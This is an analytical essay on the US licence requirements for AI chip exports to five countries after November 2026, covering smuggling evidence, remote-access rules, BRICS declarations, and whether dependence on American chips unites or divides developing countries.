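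Chinese demand is easier to see in individual projects than in national totals. In 2024 Malaysia's trade minister said that ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub in Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on rented servers containing Nvidia chips. The Journal also reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data centre that would serve INF Tech, a Shanghai company.

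Renting chips this way was generally legal at the time. The Indonesian arrangement would now need a licence under the remote access control, wherever the data centre was. Even if each Blackwell chip counted as only one H100, the 2,300 chips would be three times the limit of about 758.

The evidence of smuggling is strongest in Singapore and Malaysia. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The home affairs minister said the case involved servers worth about $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips. The American prosecution of November 2025 involves both Thailand and Malaysia. The best-known Indonesian case, the Indosat purchase, involved remote access that was lawful when the companies arranged it, rather than smuggling.

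US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Nvidia, however, said it had found no sign of diversion.

Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore is much weaker evidence of smuggling, though some commentators took it as a sign of smuggling on a huge scale. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore in the year to January 2025, but it counted sales by where customers received their invoices. Goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of its revenue.

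### Cooperation did not keep them off the list

Malaysia went furthest to meet American concerns. In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was drafting restrictions on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transhipping advanced American AI chips would need a Malaysian permit. In October 2025 Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with Washington in which it agreed to cooperate on export controls and stop Malaysian companies from undermining them.

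The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia, but not chips that Chinese customers use inside the country. Even if Malaysia enforced the permit rule perfectly, the route that BIS closed with its remote access control would stay open.

Indonesia and Thailand made more general promises. In 2025, each agreed in a joint trade statement with the United States to cooperate on export controls, but neither statement set out a permit system for AI chips.

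Singapore has been more careful about its legal position. Its ministers said in 2025 that Singapore had no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies that used deception to evade them. Prosecutors in the server case therefore relied on Singapore's own fraud law. In December 2025 Singapore also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. Folha reports that Brazil's absence from the group could count against it in licensing. Membership might help with a particular application, but it did not keep Singapore off the list.

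### The American case and its weak points

The Commerce Department said it designed the rule to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries, according to Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026). That is a good argument for the worldwide control on remote access, but it does not by itself explain why five particular countries need licences for ordinary purchases.

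Physical smuggling is the better argument for a list of countries. Once a server has left the country where the buyer first received it, American officials may have little chance of finding it. A licence requirement lets BIS ask who will own and use the chips before they are shipped. Singapore and Malaysia have had enough serious cases to justify that check. The argument for listing Thailand is weaker, but some public evidence supports it. The remote access control would have covered Indonesia's best-known case anyway, and Brazil has no public case to assess.

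There are also doubts about how the administration chose the countries. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its publication. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The administration released the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and days before Trump was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. Pressure to act quickly might explain why the same short justification covers five very different countries, but it does not show that the administration chose them wrongly.

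Licensing is also a limited way to catch smugglers. The men charged in Singapore allegedly lied to their suppliers, and a buyer willing to lie to a supplier such as Dell could also lie on a licence application. BIS can check such claims only if it has enough staff to investigate buyers and visit data centres. Smugglers can also move to a country that is not on the list, as the Carnegie Endowment predicted.

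### Five countries, five separate cases

All the cooperation described above took place before November 2026. Apart from Singapore's membership of Pax Silica, each government acted on its own or dealt with Washington bilaterally. It is unclear whether the five governments have coordinated their responses since then, or whether any has formally asked for an exemption. The public can comment on the rule until about 18 January 2027, and governments can lobby Washington privately.

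BIS's decision process encourages the five countries to act separately. BIS reviews one sale at a time and considers the controls and cooperation of the country concerned, so a government can improve its own companies' chances without helping those of other countries. The five also have different arguments. Malaysia can cite its permit system, and Singapore can cite its prosecutions and its membership of Pax Silica. Brazil's best argument is that BIS has produced no evidence of diversion there, but to make it, Brazil would have to stress its differences from Singapore and Malaysia, where such evidence exists.

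## Does dependence on American chips unite or divide the Global South?

President Lula and other leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies argue that developing countries share an interest in fair access to AI. Critics of US chip policy expect dependence on American chips to divide these countries, because Washington grants licences one country at a time and tends to favour governments with money, energy or strategic weight. Defenders of the controls reply that most poor countries lose little from them, because they lack the capital, electricity and skilled staff to use even the chips that US rules let them buy.

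### The case for a common cause

Nearly every developing country that wants leading AI chips has to buy or rent hardware subject to US law, and Washington can change the terms without asking anyone, as it did for Brazil in November 2026. Even a country with good access today therefore has reason to want published criteria, advance notice and a way to appeal. A group that combined Gulf capital with the Indian and Brazilian markets would also be harder for Washington to ignore than any member alone.

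Lula made the argument in moral terms at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and now also includes Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the UAE. In a separate statement on AI governance, BRICS leaders called for cooperation "to facilitate access to AI technology and critical components" and said they wanted to "avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains". Advanced chips are plainly critical components, but the statement mentions neither chips nor export controls.

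The group's later texts are no more specific. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers supported "enhancing accessibility of AI resources" (reproduced in Backer, 2026, *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting*). In another paragraph they condemned "unilateral coercive measures that are contrary to international law" and said these deepen the digital divide. Their examples were economic sanctions, so it is unclear whether chip licensing counts. India issued the document as chair because the ministers could not agree on a joint statement, owing to a split over the war in Iran, not AI.

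BRICS leaders agreed on a declaration in New Delhi that September after negotiating over differences between Iran and the UAE, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). The sharpest criticism of the chip controls came from Xi Jinping, the leader of China, which is their main target. He used the summit to attack countries that disrupt AI supply chains with blacklists and technology curbs, and he offered BRICS members a "community" for open-source AI. The joint declaration did not explicitly endorse his offer and called more generally for cooperation on AI accessibility and safety, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, which summarises a Japan Times story.

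### A declaration Washington could sign

The broadest text is the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which India hosted that February. Governments that endorsed it recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" and took note of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration does not mention export controls. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that both the United States and China endorsed it. The United States could do so without changing any export licences, which suggests that the wording demanded little.

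The official list of endorsers has 90 countries, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Daily Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that about 118 countries took part. The list omits South Africa, Nigeria, Malaysia, Thailand and Pakistan, and includes only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. A missing name does not prove a refusal, since some of these governments may not have attended or may have had no objection to the text. A year earlier, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which also called for wider access.

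In September 2026, the Group of 77's foreign ministers met at the United Nations and spoke of acting "in solidarity and unity" and defending their collective interests (*Ministerial Declaration*, 2026). That same week, Pakistan supported slowing the development of the most powerful AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Pakistan has a direct interest in chip controls because it has needed US licences for AI chips since 2023, but its warning was about AI safety measures.

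These texts show agreement that AI is too concentrated in a few countries and that poorer countries need help to use it, but much less agreement about American chip rules. The most likely reason is that BRICS works by consensus, and China would gain from an attack on export controls while India and the UAE have good terms to protect.

All of these texts also predate the November 2026 rule. At the Rio summit, BRICS (2025) welcomed Indonesia as a member and Malaysia and Thailand as partner countries. These three and Brazil are four of the five countries BIS named, so the group now has a more concrete complaint than it had when its leaders met in September.

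### Separate dealings

The case for division starts from how the rules work. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, worked through the Diffusion Rule's limits on large cloud companies (7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country, 25% in all of them). Such a company would do best to pick three large markets:

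3 × 7% = 21%

That would leave 4% for the other 150 or so countries in the tier. Brookings expected countries such as India and Brazil to be favoured but still get less than they needed. It expected most of the others to end up "out in the cold".

BIS never enforced those limits, but bargaining can have a similar effect. US officials will listen to a government that has something to offer, and each concession it wins gives it less reason to complain on behalf of others. By late 2026 US rules treated the members of BRICS in at least five ways. China, Russia and Iran faced a presumption of denial. Egypt needed licences that BIS would normally approve, and the UAE had partial exemptions. Brazil and Indonesia had just lost their free access, while India and South Africa still had theirs. "Fair access" would mean something different for each group.

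The same governments' separate dealings are far more specific than the texts they signed together.

| Government | Joint texts on access | Its own dealings |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | BRICS 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Won a licensing exemption after lobbying the White House |
| India | BRICS 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Agreed with Washington to expand trade in GPUs |
| Saudi Arabia | New Delhi 2026 | Obtained a licence for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips |
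| Indonesia | BRICS 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Promised Washington cooperation on export controls |
| Brazil | BRICS 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Plans one supercomputer with Nvidia technology and another with Huawei's |

The New Delhi declaration is dated 19 February 2026. The next day, India joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, which the UAE had joined in January. Joining did not contradict the declaration, which called for wider access without specifying how to get it.

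Countries that negotiate separately with Washington for chips are not necessarily rivals. A licence for the UAE leaves fewer chips for Kenya only if Nvidia is short of supply. One country's success can also help another, as when Emirati officials cited India's favoured status in arguing for their own. In November 2025, the UAE announced a $1 billion programme for AI projects in Africa. This could spread access, although African users would then depend on the UAE as well as the United States.

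Competition for data centres is a more likely source of conflict. Developers can choose between countries, and a licence requirement makes a site riskier. In *The AI Diffusion Framework* (early 2025), Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, expected Australia to pick up projects that the Diffusion Rule would drive out of Malaysia. India could gain in the same way after November 2026. That would give it a commercial reason not to help the five named countries make their case, though there is no sign yet that it has lobbied against them.

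### Countries with few chips to restrict

When the Biden administration released the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence. According to Harithas, a common reply to critics is that the rule affected only a handful of countries, because most AI data centres were already in the United States and allied countries.

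Three bodies of research, each using a different method, support that description of where the chips are. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks the capacity of individual data centres. According to its figures, which Harithas uses, the United States had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and the Tier 1 countries together had more than three quarters.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, compiled a list of 500 AI supercomputers from public records. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power on the list, China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%. The list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and secretive owners are probably under-represented.

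Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford checked the websites of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies for sites where customers could rent AI chips at the end of 2024. Only 32 countries had one, according to The New York Times. American companies ran 87 of the sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. This method counts a small site the same as a huge one and misses chips that governments or companies keep for their own use. It is still the most useful of the three for a start-up in a poor country, which is much more likely to rent chips than to buy them.

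Most African countries had no such site. Their difficulty becomes clear if one asks what it would take to use up the Diffusion Rule's cap of about 50,000 H100s. Harithas puts the cost of the chips at roughly $1.25 billion. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its server and cooling, they would also need:

50,000 × 1.4 kW = 70 MW

That is about a sixth of Rwanda's generating capacity. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced one of the continent's largest plans, to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and another 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. The five countries' caps would have totalled about 250,000 H100s, so Cassava's chips would have used 6% of the allowance if each counted as one H100, or 12% if each counted as two.

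The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which dozens of African governments endorsed in Kigali in April 2025, proposes a $60 billion fund, affordable computing centres on the continent, training and better data. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has similar priorities. Removing US licence requirements would not pay for any of this, and no such requirement was enforced for Kenya or Nigeria.

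Harithas makes two good objections. The first is that fixed limits get tighter as AI advances. By his conversion, 50,000 H100s equal only about 13,200 GB300s, and the small-order exemption of 1,700 H100s equals fewer than 500. The second is that telling a country "you were never going to win anyway" is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". A government may resent a limit it has no current prospect of reaching, and it may reach that limit one day.

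The argument also covers fewer people than its defenders tend to imply. Chip controls are a minor matter for most developing countries, but not for those where much of the developing world's population lives. India, Indonesia and Brazil alone have nearly two billion people. According to SemiAnalysis, Malaysia was on course for about 3.5 GW of data centre capacity by 2027 and India had about 3 GW planned. Brazil had a proposal for a single campus of 4.75 GW, though most of it was still on paper.

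### The predicted turn to China

Brookings and Harithas both expected restrictions to backfire. Brookings argued that limits would push middle-tier countries to build supply chains outside US control and form closer technology ties with China. Harithas thought a simple switch to China was less likely than a "Third Way", in which some of these countries would develop modest AI systems of their own. For example, they might design specialised chips together or base them on RISC-V, a chip design standard that anyone can use.

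Neither prediction has had a fair test, because BIS never enforced the rule that prompted them, and the November 2026 rule restricts far fewer countries and is only weeks old. The period between the two rules at least shows what countries chose when American chips were available. The Gulf states bought American chips, India's purchases were overwhelmingly American, and Brazil wanted both American and Chinese hardware. As for a joint alternative, the only shared digital infrastructure that the BRICS foreign ministers discussed in May 2026 was a network of submarine cables.

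Supply also limited any turn to Chinese chips. Harithas cites a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. Nvidia's best chip was 5.6 to 8 times as fast as the 910B. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for China. The estimates are too far apart to establish how many chips Huawei could make, but under either one it could not have met demand from its Chinese customers.

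Huawei's known export offers were tiny by comparison. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the remarks within a day or so. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered chips in the low thousands to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed a deal. Huawei has since planned a large increase in production, to about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what it could export now. An order of a few thousand chips would be enough for a government data centre in Brazil, but it would not replace the 35,000 Blackwells that Washington approved for Humain.

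Chinese AI models have spread much further than Chinese chips. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and each copy costs the developer almost nothing, so China can supply every country at once. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. An Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that was also built on Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese AI DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing services, and its estimate includes people who use DeepSeek's free chatbot without downloading the model.

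Harithas was therefore more accurate about software than about hardware. He predicted that China would attract developers with good, cheap open models, though he expected chip restrictions to be a main cause. The models' low price and high quality explain their popularity just as well, and Singapore adopted Qwen while it could still buy Nvidia chips freely. Using Qwen makes a country less dependent on companies such as OpenAI. If the model runs on Nvidia's chips, the country still depends on Nvidia, although an efficient model may need fewer chips.

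### Is a common demand enough?

Countries with very unequal access can still share a position. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. More than 100 governments came to support the idea, although few had factories that could make a vaccine. They could agree on this demand because it would help the producers among them directly and the others through cheaper supplies. In June 2022 they obtained a much narrower waiver than they had sought.

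Governments could make a similar demand about chips by asking BIS to publish its evidence before it lists a country, and to let a locally owned company earn the same exemption as an American one by filing the same reports. Brazil and Malaysia would benefit at once. India and Kenya would gain some protection against a future listing, and the poorest countries could ask for subsidised computing time in return for their support. The members could do all this without having equal numbers of chips or taking China's side.

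Developing countries have little leverage over US chip controls. The vaccine campaign took place at the WTO, which decides by consensus, so rich countries needed poor ones to agree. BIS can grant or refuse a licence without any foreign government's consent. To put pressure on Washington, developing countries would have to withhold something it wants, such as investment or cooperation against smuggling, until it changed the rules for all of them. The UAE and Malaysia have already offered those things separately. China will host the next BRICS summit, in 2027, and will probably push for stronger language on technology curbs, but India and the UAE will find a text harder to sign the more it resembles China's own complaint.
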